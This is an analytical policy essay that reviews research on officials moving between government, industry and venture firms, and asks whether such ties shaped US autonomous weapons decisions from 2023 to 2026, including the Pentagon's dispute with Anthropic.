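### Former officials at venture firms

Eliet-Doillet's study comes closest to the career moves covered here. She identified 416 people who went from federal agencies to 340 venture firms, where they led investments in 1,057 startups or sat on their boards. Startups with a former official in one of these roles received about $1 million more in federal contracts and grants over the next five years. The average startup in her sample had received $260,000 in the five years before.

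A simple comparison could not establish this, because venture firms might send their former officials to the most promising startups, or to those about to apply for government money, and such startups would win more awards anyway. Eliet-Doillet needed officials to become available for reasons unrelated to the startups.

Eliet-Doillet used the government shutdown that began on December 22, 2018, to estimate the effect of having a former official. Congress and President Trump could not agree on funding for a border wall, and for 35 days about 800,000 federal employees stayed home or worked without pay. Some of them quit. Agencies lost people at different rates, and each agency buys from different industries, so some startups were suddenly in a better position than others to gain a former official with relevant experience. Using only these differences, she estimated that the gain from having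 a former official was between $0.8 million and $1.1 million in 601 investments made during the following 12 months.

The shutdown closed nine departments, including Agriculture, Treasury and Homeland Security, but not the Pentagon, so the estimate provides little evidence about officers and Pentagon civilians who join a fund. Only 5 percent of the startups were in industries where the government is the main customer, such as defense and aerospace. The shutdown may also have affected awards directly, for example if an agency that had lost contracting staff awarded less money or awarded it later. A few large awards also strongly influence the average, because at least three-quarters of the startups had received nothing in the five years before.

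Eliet-Doillet also looked for signs of favors by comparing each startup's awards before and after a former official joined. She found that most of the increase came afterward. She describes the earlier changes as small and insignificant, but one of her estimates is statistically significant and shows that a startup was about ten percentage points more likely to win an award from some part of the government two years before the official joined. She found no significant rise at that stage in awards from the official's own former department, where a favor would be most likely.

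One of her tests uses a law that bars former senior officials from contacting their old unit on behalf of an employer for a year after leaving. They may still contact other units, so a former Army official may call DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Startups that hired these officials won almost nothing from the old unit until the year was over, but they won awards from other units throughout. If officials contributed only their knowledge of procedures, the ban should have made little difference, so personal access probably matters too. The evidence is weaker because the ban covers only senior officials, while the sample includes people at many levels of seniority.

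The gains appeared mainly in startups that a venture firm invested in after the official joined it, while those already in its portfolio did not clearly benefit. Former officials may therefore be most useful for predicting what the government will buy, much as Admiral Stavridis did when he advised Carlyle to invest in Pacific shipyards.

Eliet-Doillet's example of Radiant, a startup developing a portable nuclear reactor, shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Rachel Slaybaugh ran a research program at the Department of Energy's agency for advanced projects, and Radiant took part in it. She then joined the venture firm DCVC and in 2022 helped lead a $12.6 million investment in the company. Radiant had received $50,000 from the Air Force before that investment, and in 2023 the Air Force and the Department of Energy each awarded it about $1.3 million. Slaybaugh is a nuclear scientist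 who already knew the company's work, so she had good reason to invest and Radiant had good reason to want her as an investor. Nothing in Eliet-Doillet's account supports a more suspicious explanation, though the dates alone could suggest one to an outsider.

Startups with former officials were also about 8 percentage points more likely to raise another round of investment. But they were no more likely to go public or be bought for more than investors had put in. Fund managers earn most of their carried interest from such successes, so the awards may have helped startups survive without leading to large profits. Many of the startups were still young in 2025, when Eliet-Doillet stopped following them, and some may still succeed.

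### Japan's complete record

American researchers have to piece together careers from company biographies and LinkedIn profiles, but Japan requires its civil servants to report the job they take after government and publishes the reports. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, used these reports to follow every official who took such a job between 2009 and 2019, more than 12,000 people. In Japan, this move out of government is called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Officials usually leave at around 60 and rarely go back.

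Incerti matched companies that hired a former official with similar companies that did not. Government loans to the hiring companies grew by about 3 billion yen more by the second and third years, then returned to their earlier level by the fifth. Loans increased after hires from the finance ministry and the economy and industry ministry, which have the most influence over lending and industrial policy, but hires from other ministries had no visible effect. When Incerti matched companies on two years of earlier history instead of one, the overall result was no longer statistically clear. For hires from the two economic ministries, only the increase in the year of the hire remained clear.

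He also examined 47 newspaper announcements that a very senior official would join a listed company. Shares rose by about 2.2 percent when the official became an executive, manager or adviser, but hardly moved when the official became a board director. Investors apparently expected more from officials who worked inside the company than from those who sat on its board.

Incerti's most original finding is that the ministries themselves benefit. About half of the officials went to nonprofit or public organizations, many of which depend on government money, and nonprofits received larger government contracts when a former official was among their directors. Incerti argues that ministries pay modest salaries and need to promise a good job later to attract able recruits, so they steer work toward organizations that will provide one. This differs from a company hiring a former official for favors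 or knowledge. The Pentagon does not place its retirees as systematically, but it too has to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere, and it may therefore be reluctant to restrict their later careers.

Japan differs from the United States in ways that limit the comparison. Its officials are mostly generalists, so companies hire them more for their connections than for technical skill, whereas a Pentagon engineer may have technical skills that companies want. Loans are also a poor measure of what a defense official could do for a company. Japan's Ministry of Defense sends an unusually large share of its retirees to listed companies, but it would help those companies through equipment orders, which Incerti did not study.

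### Profits of the largest contractors

Former officials might also help a contractor earn more on the sales it already has. Brewen, Couchman and Harvey (2020), three Navy supply officers, examined this in their student thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Do Corporate Officers' Political Connections affect Dod Contractor Profitability?* They cite the bribery scandal around Leonard Francis, a contractor known as "Fat Leonard" who serviced Navy ships, as a reason for the research. Two of their colleagues at a base in Japan had been arrested in the scandal.

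One study looked at publicly traded American companies that appeared on a list of the top 100 defense contractors between 2009 and 2018, which gave 330 yearly results. It paired each result with a company in the same industry that had similar revenue but did no Pentagon business. The contractors' profits were 5.2 percent of their assets, compared with 4.3 percent for the other companies.

Political connections explained little of the gap. Companies whose chief executive had strong connections led their peers by about one percentage point more than other contractors did, but there were only 19 such results and the difference could be chance. The share of strongly connected directors on a company's board was at most marginally linked to profits.

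The thesis measures the revolving door poorly. Brewen and colleagues count a person as connected for serving on the board of a national organization such as the Boy Scouts of America. They put Boeing's chief executive in their highest category because he also chaired an industry lobby group, which is not a government job. They also paired companies roughly, comparing Lockheed Martin with Volvo for 2018.

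The thesis's estimate of $11.4 billion in excess profits is not usable, because it applies the 0.9-point gap, which is a share of companies' assets, to all the money that Congress approves each year for federal agencies, including agencies that buy no weapons. A contractor may also show a high return on assets because the government finances part of its work, and it therefore needs fewer assets of its own. The thesis does show that companies with strongly connected chief executives got 73 percent of their revenue from the Pentagon, compared with 49 percent for the rest.

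### What sales figures leave out about weapons rules

Contract records give a drone's price but not how it chooses targets, so an order for 1,000 drones that need a soldier's permission to attack looks the same in the data as an order for 1,000 that do not. A company's sales could double without any change in the Pentagon's rules, and the Pentagon could loosen a rule years before the first large order.

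The statistical methods would miss the most likely effect of a rule change, even if it were large. Emery and Faccio remove anything that raises an agency's purchases from a whole industry in a given year. If former investors persuaded the Pentagon to let more weapons choose their own targets, and orders then rose for every drone maker, they would treat the increase as background. Luechinger and Moser do much the same when they subtract industry-wide stock movements from a company's. These are sensible ways to test whether one company got special treatment, but they make it impossible to detect a favor to the whole industry.

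Luechinger and Moser describe one case that involved a rule. In the 1990s John Deutch, then the Pentagon's purchasing chief and a former advisory board member of the arms maker Martin Marietta, took up a proposal from the company's head and approved a rule that let the Pentagon pay part of the cost of mergers between contractors. He later became deputy secretary and approved Martin Marietta's merger with Lockheed, which eventually cost the Pentagon more than $1 billion. But the rule was also open to other merging contractors, and Pentagon leaders already expected the industry to shrink after the Cold War, so an official with no ties to Martin Marietta might have approved it too.

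The samples also miss many of the people and companies involved in autonomous weapons. Emery and Faccio's data end in 2018, a year after Luckey and his partners founded Anduril. They cover listed companies and large private ones, so a retired general who advises a small drone startup would probably not appear. Like GAO's counts, the data include little information about officials who join funds. None of the studies covers people who, like Marc Andreessen, advise the Pentagon part time and keep their companies.

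Emery and Faccio found that firms hired roughly 16 to 29 percent more officials who had recently left in the year after an agency's rules for their industry became substantially stricter, though the lower figure is statistically weak. Companies seem to want people who understand new rules. If that holds for drone makers, a stricter version of Directive 3000.09 could bring more former officials into the industry, and a researcher who only counted moves might wrongly conclude that the industry was gaining influence.

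The finding on renegotiation suggests companies that hire a former official may get a modest deal first and improve the terms later. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be a series of software updates after approval, each small enough to avoid a new review. No study has tested whether companies with former officials do this more often.

To test whether career moves between defense tech investors and the Pentagon affect autonomous weapons policy, a researcher would need to know how the military classified each weapon, who approved it, which tests it passed, which updates followed, and what financial ties the officials involved had. The annual reports on autonomous weapons that Congress requires through 2029 should contain some of this information, but the Pentagon does not have to publish them. Even with full access, the researcher would have far fewer decisions to compare than the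 10.6 million contracts in Emery and Faccio's data, and one unusual weapon could change the result.

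## Do officials write softer rules when they may leave for industry?

A drone maker would benefit from a looser version of Directive 3000.09 even if nobody steered a contract its way. That benefit can't be seen in contract data, but economists have also studied how strict officials are, looking at how many rules their agencies write, how often they inspect companies and how severely they punish them. These studies are more relevant to autonomy policy because the directive is a rule and the dispute is about how strict it should be. However, nearly all of them cover civilian agencies, and more of them examine how officials apply rules than how they write them.

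### A salary line that shows who wants to leave

Researchers usually can't tell that an official wanted an industry job until he takes one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses a pay threshold to detect that interest earlier. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency covers only senior officials, which for most civil servants meant those with basic pay of at least $172,400 in 2021. An official paid just below that could join a company and call former colleagues about most matters the next day instead of waiting a year. An official who hopes to profit from her contacts therefore has a reason to turn down a small raise that would put her over the threshold.

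Their model shows how much pay she would give up to stay below the line:

share of pay given up = (λ × θ × τ) / (r − μ)

Suppose an official has a 10 percent chance each year of an outside offer (λ = 0.1), which would pay 1.5 times her government salary (θ = 1.5). She loses one of her 27 remaining working years to the ban, or about 3.7 percent of her private earnings (τ = 0.037). She discounts future money by 10 percent a year (r = 0.10), and her pay grows by 4 percent a year (μ = 0.04). She would then give up about 9 percent of her salary.

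To see whether people do this, the three economists obtained nearly 22 million yearly payroll records of federal civilian employees from 2004 to 2021. For each of 151 agencies, they counted the staff in each $1,000 pay band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the line. They then checked for "bunching", meaning more people just below the line and fewer just above it than the curve predicts. Federal workers also cluster at the top of each pay grade, so the economists adjusted for that separately.

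Bunching appeared in 35 agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, but not in the other 116, which include the Environmental Protection Agency and the FBI. On average across the agencies with bunching, an employee who was only just willing to stay below the line gave up $11,275 a year (at the SEC it was $40,000). In those agencies, an average of 31 percent of staff close to the line responded to it, measured by how many people were missing from the pay range just above it. Only about 1 percent of the employees whom the economists could follow over time were ever within $5,000 below the line.

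The SEC provides the best check on the method. Its staff were exempt from the ban for about ten years, until April 2014. The agency had argued that the ban made it hard to recruit talented people from the industry, according to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no bunching at the SEC before the exemption ended and a clear cluster afterward, so the ban, rather than an oddity in the pay scale, seems to have caused it. When they tested a false salary threshold $20,000 lower, only three agencies showed bunching.

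### Fewer rules, and a better test at the SEC

Agencies with bunching had about half as many paperwork regulations in force as comparable agencies, and those regulations cost companies less to follow. These agencies were also 24.5 percentage points less likely to publish a new or proposed rule in any given month. The difference held for both important and routine rules.

This comparison is weak evidence on whether officials write softer rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues stress that bunching is not randomly distributed across agencies. They adjust for 50 features of each agency, such as its independence from the White House, but the agencies still do very different jobs. Those with bunching include the Census Bureau and a board that manages federal employees' retirement savings, neither of which has much reason to regulate companies, while the Environmental Protection Agency exists largely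 to do so. The size of the gap also differs between versions of the study, from about 34 regulations per agency in the 2023 draft to 8.9 in their later summary for ProMarket.

The later summary adds a more convincing test, which compares people within one agency. When the SEC's exemption ended, its lawyers above the salary line had less to offer a future employer, and they began to bring more enforcement actions. The agency's mission did not change at the same time, so the loss of outside opportunities is a plausible cause. This is good evidence that the prospect of an industry job can soften an official's conduct, but it concerns lawsuits against companies rather than the writing of rules.

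### What a longer or shorter ban would do

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used their model to estimate the effects of other policies. The results changed between drafts. The earliest draft survives in a summary by Drexel University's LeBow business school, *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023).

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with bunching | 13 | 35 | 33 |
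| Share of staff who respond | 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Pay given up, as a share of salary | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| **Two-year ban:** leniency | −2% | −0.1% | −0.5% |
| People willing to work for the government | −0.14% | −0.05% | −0.13% |
| **No ban:** leniency | almost +3% | +1.3% | +1.7% |
| People willing to work for the government | +0.07% | +0.1% | +0.2% |
| **Leniency twice as risky:** leniency | not given | −50% | −50% |
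| People willing to work for the government | not given | −3.0% | −4.1% |

In every draft, changing the length of the ban has very little effect. A longer ban leads more people to stay below the pay threshold at which it applies. They give up more government pay, so they have more reason to please a future employer and make the money back later. In the July draft, a two-year ban makes staff slightly more lenient in 11 of the 15 agencies listed individually, and average leniency falls only because staff at some others, such as NASA, become stricter.

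The model's estimate that closer monitoring cuts leniency by 50 percent comes mostly from its assumption that the risk of being caught rises with the square of an official's leniency. Under that assumption, doubling the risk roughly halves the most profitable amount of leniency, regardless of the payroll data. It is still reasonable to expect officials to be more careful when someone may check their work.

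The tiny estimated effect on recruitment also rests partly on an assumption, taken from earlier research, that a 1 percent fall in the lifetime value of a government job reduces the number of willing workers by 0.25 percent. The economists counted workers without regard to skill, so their result is of little use in judging whether the Pentagon could still attract a leading expert on drone software. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states adopted revolving door laws, and that the decline was especially strong among moderates and independents. Running for office is a very different decision from taking an agency job, but the finding shows that career restrictions can change who seeks a government position.

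### Patent examiners and insurance commissioners

Studies that follow individual officials can show who received lenient treatment. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined more than a million US patent applications. Many patent examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

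Several facts count against the explanation that examiners simply join firms that file excellent applications. The Patent Office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. The economists compared each examiner's decisions for a future employer with that examiner's decisions for other firms. The extra patents were also worse, with later patents citing them 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

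Examiners also granted 6 to 11 percent more patents to firms that never hired them but were in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, presumably because they hoped to work in that area and did not know which firms would have openings. The effect was largest in years when firms were hiring. This makes it more plausible that a Pentagon official would favor startups in general and not just one. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasize that such favoritism does not require an explicit deal. They also caution that their results alone do not justify restricting later jobs, since the prospect of such jobs may attract better examiners and make them work harder.

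The Patent Office is one of the agencies where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no significant bunching. The two results are compatible because examiners who leave early earn far less than $172,400 and have no ban to avoid. An agency can therefore have a serious revolving-door problem without significant bunching at the salary line. Bunching also can't be used to study a Pentagon under secretary, whose fixed salary is above the line, or military officers, who are not in the civilian payroll data.

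In insurance, each state has a commissioner who can order an examination of any insurer to check that it can pay its customers' claims. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) covers 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37 percent went to work in the insurance industry afterward. Compared with the others, they held 9 percent fewer examinations a year and were 13.6 percent less likely to order one ahead of schedule, which commissioners do when an insurer looks unsafe. Their examinations were 7 percent less likely to make an insurer correct its published accounts. The gap was larger for big insurers, which are the most likely employers.

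This could also happen if commissioners who already sympathized with insurers were the most likely to join them. Tenekedjieva tested this using 14 changes to state laws on commissioners' later jobs. After a law became stricter, commissioners bound for the industry held more examinations and demanded more corrections. If sympathy alone had explained their leniency, the law should have made no difference. Her estimate that the leniency costs consumers up to $27 billion a year is much less certain, because it extrapolates a national total from the few corrections that lenient commissioners probably failed to order. Grace and Phillips (2008), in *Regulator Performance, Regulatory Environment and Outcomes*, found a smaller harm in car insurance, where prices were only slightly higher under regulators who later joined the industry.

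*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) cites 1986 research by Cohen on members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies. Commissioners who went on to work in the industry voted in its favor more often during their last year in office. The timing fits the quid pro quo hypothesis, though the commissioners' views may also have changed.

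### Officials who were tougher before they left

The SEC's trial lawyers often leave to defend companies against the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 of them through 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. On average, those who left were no softer than their colleagues, and they won larger damages in cases that ended in damages.

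SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in SEC cases were the toughest. Lawyers who left for a firm that handled more SEC cases than three-quarters of the others had 28 percent higher damages in their cases than lawyers who left for a typical firm. Prosecutors were also somewhat more likely to bring criminal charges in their cases, and the SEC was somewhat more likely to sue the company's chief executive. Che's model predicts this pattern when employers want skill. But lawyers who left for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington or joined firms full of former SEC staff, where their contacts would have been worth most.

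The study covers only cases the SEC chose to file. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have argued against suing, and no public record would show it. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had little choice but to sue, and again found no sign of leniency. They also note that their results may not hold for rule writing.

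Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online résumés of current and former bank regulators to see when people left for private jobs. If banks rewarded leniency, regulators should find it harder to leave during a crackdown, but more of them left at such times. Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators learn complicated rules while enforcing them and then sell that knowledge, which fits Zheng's idea that officials may prefer such rules. The economists call their test somewhat naive because statewide totals can hide favors to particular banks.

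Evidence from the companies' side is similar. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator, with little sign of lighter fines. The data covered only public penalties, so the paper concludes only that any trading of favors was not flagrant.

### Officials who came from industry

All these results concern officials leaving government. Many of the Pentagon's recent appointees moved the other way, and there is less evidence about such people. In a smaller sample of 195 pairs of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

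In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies that issued fines between 2000 and 2022. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before their appointment. Agencies run by heads with that experience issued 14 percent more regulation, weighted by importance, and took 53 percent more enforcement actions. The money involved in those actions was several times higher, although a few very large penalties could account for much of that. These agencies' rules were also longer and more complicated. A later version of the study, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), reports the same pattern.

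This seems to contradict the finding that agencies with bunching write fewer rules. Kalmenovitz helped write both studies, but they measure different things. Bunching shows that career staff want to keep the option of moving to industry, whereas Duchin and Wang compare periods when the same agency had different leaders. Presidents choose those leaders, and one who wants a crackdown may look for an executive who knows the industry's tricks. Duchin and Wang's study also appears to count private employers in general, so it could classify a banker who ran a transport agency as someone from the industry.

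### Why the results differ

Leniency seems to depend partly on whether outsiders can see it. An SEC lawsuit ends in a public judgment or settlement with a sum of money attached, but when an insurance commissioner doesn't order an examination, there is no document for a journalist to read and no obvious victim until an insurer fails. In their last year before leaving, commissioners in the insurance study increased the number of examinations, which outsiders could count, but these examinations still had milder consequences for insurers.

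Supervision matters too. The law requires a supervisor to review every patent decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and want their units to process more applications. SEC lawyers, by contrast, face a judge and a hostile legal team. Tenekedjieva thinks the level of government explains much of the difference within finance, since other research finds that state regulators are softer than federal ones. But the level of government can't be the whole explanation, because the Patent Office is federal.

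Employers also want different things. A firm that defends companies against the SEC may hire an official because it has seen how good an opponent she is, and her toughness creates business for the firm. But a strict examination directly costs an insurer money, and a patent lawyer's clients want patents. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that, for reasons like these, the revolving door has no single effect. They examined the leaders of America's 500 largest listed companies and found that, of the 495 with a government background, the largest group came from the military.

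Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Studies that match a particular decision with a particular future employer found the clearest leniency, while studies of totals or averages are more likely to miss it. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

### How far this applies to autonomous weapons

No study measures whether officials with industry prospects write or apply autonomy rules differently. The counts of regulations are a poor guide here, because they cover rules that agencies impose on the public, while Directive 3000.09 is an instruction from the Pentagon to its own staff. A looser directive would not show up as fewer rules or less paperwork, and it could be longer than the present one and still allow more weapons.

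The findings on patents and insurance are more useful for the early steps in the Pentagon's process, where one person or office can be lenient without a vote. A service official's decision that a drone doesn't need senior review resembles an insurance commissioner's choice not to examine an insurer. The official must write down the reason, but outsiders will rarely see it. Much the same is true when an official judges a software update too small for a new review or approves an easy test plan for a cheap drone.

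Senior review is harder to influence because one lenient official cannot approve a weapon alone. There are also so few companies and votes that reporters would notice if an under secretary joined a drone maker soon after approving its product. A waiver is easier to influence because the deputy secretary can grant it alone, but Congress would learn of it within 30 days.

Secrecy makes it easier for an official to hide a favor to one company but harder to build a general reputation for leniency. In patent cases, the examiner's name is on the cover page of each letter to the applicant's lawyers, who can remember who was helpful. A drone company may learn who handled its own request, but its rivals probably won't. The concentration of investors makes a reputation easier to build, since a venture firm with stakes in several drone makers may hear about the same official from all of them.

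People harmed by lax regulation can sometimes go to court, as when a business asks a judge to cancel a bad patent that threatens it. A civilian who lives where the military might use an autonomous drone has no practical way to challenge its approval, so officials are more likely to hear complaints from companies whose products they delay. In this respect, autonomous weapons policy may be more prone to leniency than insurance or patent regulation.

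Unlike regulators in those fields, the armed forces have to use what they approve. An insurance commissioner loses little when an insurer turns out to be unsound, while an officer who accepts an unreliable drone may endanger his own troops. The military therefore has a strong reason to reject weapons that don't work or that attack friendly forces. It has less reason to reject a drone that otherwise works as intended but too often mistakes civilians for fighters.

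Test engineers are the closest equivalent to the tougher SEC lawyers. Drone makers need people who can find faults in targeting software, so an engineer who hopes to be hired by one has reason to find them. But employers have a harder time seeing her skill when test reports are classified, and a fund that wants introductions to senior officers has no use for that skill.

The results on SEC lawyers and agency heads are mildly reassuring about officials who come from industry, at least those who have really left their companies. They do not cover advisers such as Marc Andreessen, who kept his firm. Comparing officials with one another also will not reveal a bias they have in common if nearly all of them share a background. Platt (2021) found that none of the managers in the SEC's enforcement division had ever worked for law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, and Platt notes in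 a draft that the overwhelming majority had worked for firms that defend companies. The Pentagon would have the same problem if its reviewers all came from the armed forces or the arms industry, and none from groups that investigate civilian deaths.

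## Did people with investor ties change the decisions of 2023 to 2026?

There have been too few decisions on autonomous weapons to compare statistically, so researchers have to look for influence case by case. The public evidence is not enough to trace any of the main decisions since 2023 to investor ties. In some cases, the ties are an unlikely explanation. In others, people with investor ties helped make the decision, but the documents that would show how they used their influence are not public.

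For each decision, it helps to ask who drafted and signed it, who stood to gain, whether its backers held the same view before they took office, and whether officials without investor ties would have done the same. In the verdicts below, "supported" would mean the evidence favors investor ties over other explanations. "Possible" means someone with ties took part and could have made a difference, but other explanations fit about as well. "Unsupported" means no public evidence points to such a person, or the evidence points to someone else.

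| Decision | Who signed or announced it | Known part of people with investor ties | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reissue of Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Kathleen Hicks | None in the drafting | Unsupported |
| Replicator, August 2023 | Hicks | None in the decision | Unsupported |
| "Any lawful use" term, January 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Emil Michael negotiated it with Anthropic | Possible |
| Ban on Anthropic, February and March 2026 | President Trump and Hegseth | Michael wrote the justification | Unsupported |
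| Order to rewrite the directive, June 2026 | Trump | Drafters unknown | Unsupported |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Hegseth | Owen West leads the team setting it up | Possible |
| Project Meridian, September 2026 | Hegseth | Musk and Luckey are directors; Michael commissions the study | Possible |

### The 2023 directive

Kathleen Hicks, who approved the reissue as deputy secretary, had spent most of her career at the Pentagon and the think tank CSIS. Michael Horowitz, whose office ran the update, was a political scientist from the University of Pennsylvania who had written about autonomous weapons for years. He told reporters that the timing was due to a requirement that the Pentagon reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* quotes him calling the result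 "not a major policy change."

The new text still made autonomous weapons easier to approve. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, said that version had left officials unsure how to start a review or whom to ask. He said the new one gave them a working procedure. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the update would give program managers a green light, because they would now know which criteria to meet.

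The update also widened the exemptions from senior review, adding one for weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out that a robot dog carrying supplies could now have an autonomous cannon to defend itself, and could use it if it wandered near enemy tanks. Another change lets people supervise missile defenses such as the Army's Patriot remotely, so a battery could keep firing after jamming had cut the supervisor off. That might save lives during a missile attack, but it might also lead to deaths if the system fired in error, as Patriot did in 2003.

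Nothing public suggests that Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary at the time, or his former companies asked for the change to missile defense. Austin had ties to private equity and to Raytheon, which makes Patriot, so an outsider with only names and dates could build a case against this decision too. But Hicks signed the directive, and the change suited a wider Pentagon effort to spread out its defenses. The services' written comments on the drafts, from 2022, would show who asked for the change.

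### Replicator

Seven months later, Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field cheap autonomous systems in large numbers, and said its aim was to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the program to force early decisions about which AI was reliable enough to put in weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review.

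Drone makers and their investors stood to gain from the program, but the first drone the Pentagon publicly named for it, in 2024, came from AeroVironment, a listed company founded in 1971. The Pentagon named products from Anduril later that year.

Investors had tried to influence the Pentagon's thinking. Thirteen investors and technology companies had sent Austin their letter only two months before Hicks's announcement. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt had advised against supporting a global ban on autonomous weapons. Doug Beck, who had come from Apple, led the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran much of Replicator. The Biden years are therefore an imperfect baseline, because officials were hearing from the industry even though few had worked in it.

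None of this shows that Hicks needed persuading. Apple does not sell drones, and her speech at the Andreessen Horowitz event came the year after she announced Replicator. Ukraine was already using cheap drones in large numbers, and Pentagon planners had worried about China for a decade. Her calendar for the summer of 2023 would show whether she met investors while she was planning the program, but a meeting alone would not prove that they gave her the idea.

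Hicks's 2023 decisions are a useful comparison with later ones because she wanted many more autonomous systems quickly and still left senior review in place. The Pentagon was just as enthusiastic about autonomous drones in 2023 as in 2026, so investor ties alone may not explain its later enthusiasm.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin summarized the emails and memos that both sides filed.

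Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to block prohibited uses. The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

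In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

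The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting uses that the law allows. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders, at a December 2025 meeting, had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander has good reason not to rely on a tool if its maker might have to approve a use in the middle of a battle, and arms manufacturers do not normally tell the military which lawful targets it may attack.

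On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the term compulsory in the Pentagon's AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

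Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with the company.

The statute he cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government more typically gives the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the company had become hostile, partly because it had aired the dispute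 in the press.

### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that each required a separate case. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to buy from another supplier.

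The case in Washington had the opposite outcome. On April 8, a federal appeals court refused to block the second designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On September 25, the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

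The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different designations and different stages in a model's life. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic can do nothing to a model after delivering it. The government had also argued in her court that the company could secretly change a model before delivery. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). That concern would apply to any AI supplier, as the government conceded in California when it said that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The courts therefore disagree largely about how much to defer to the defense secretary when he says that he distrusts a particular supplier.

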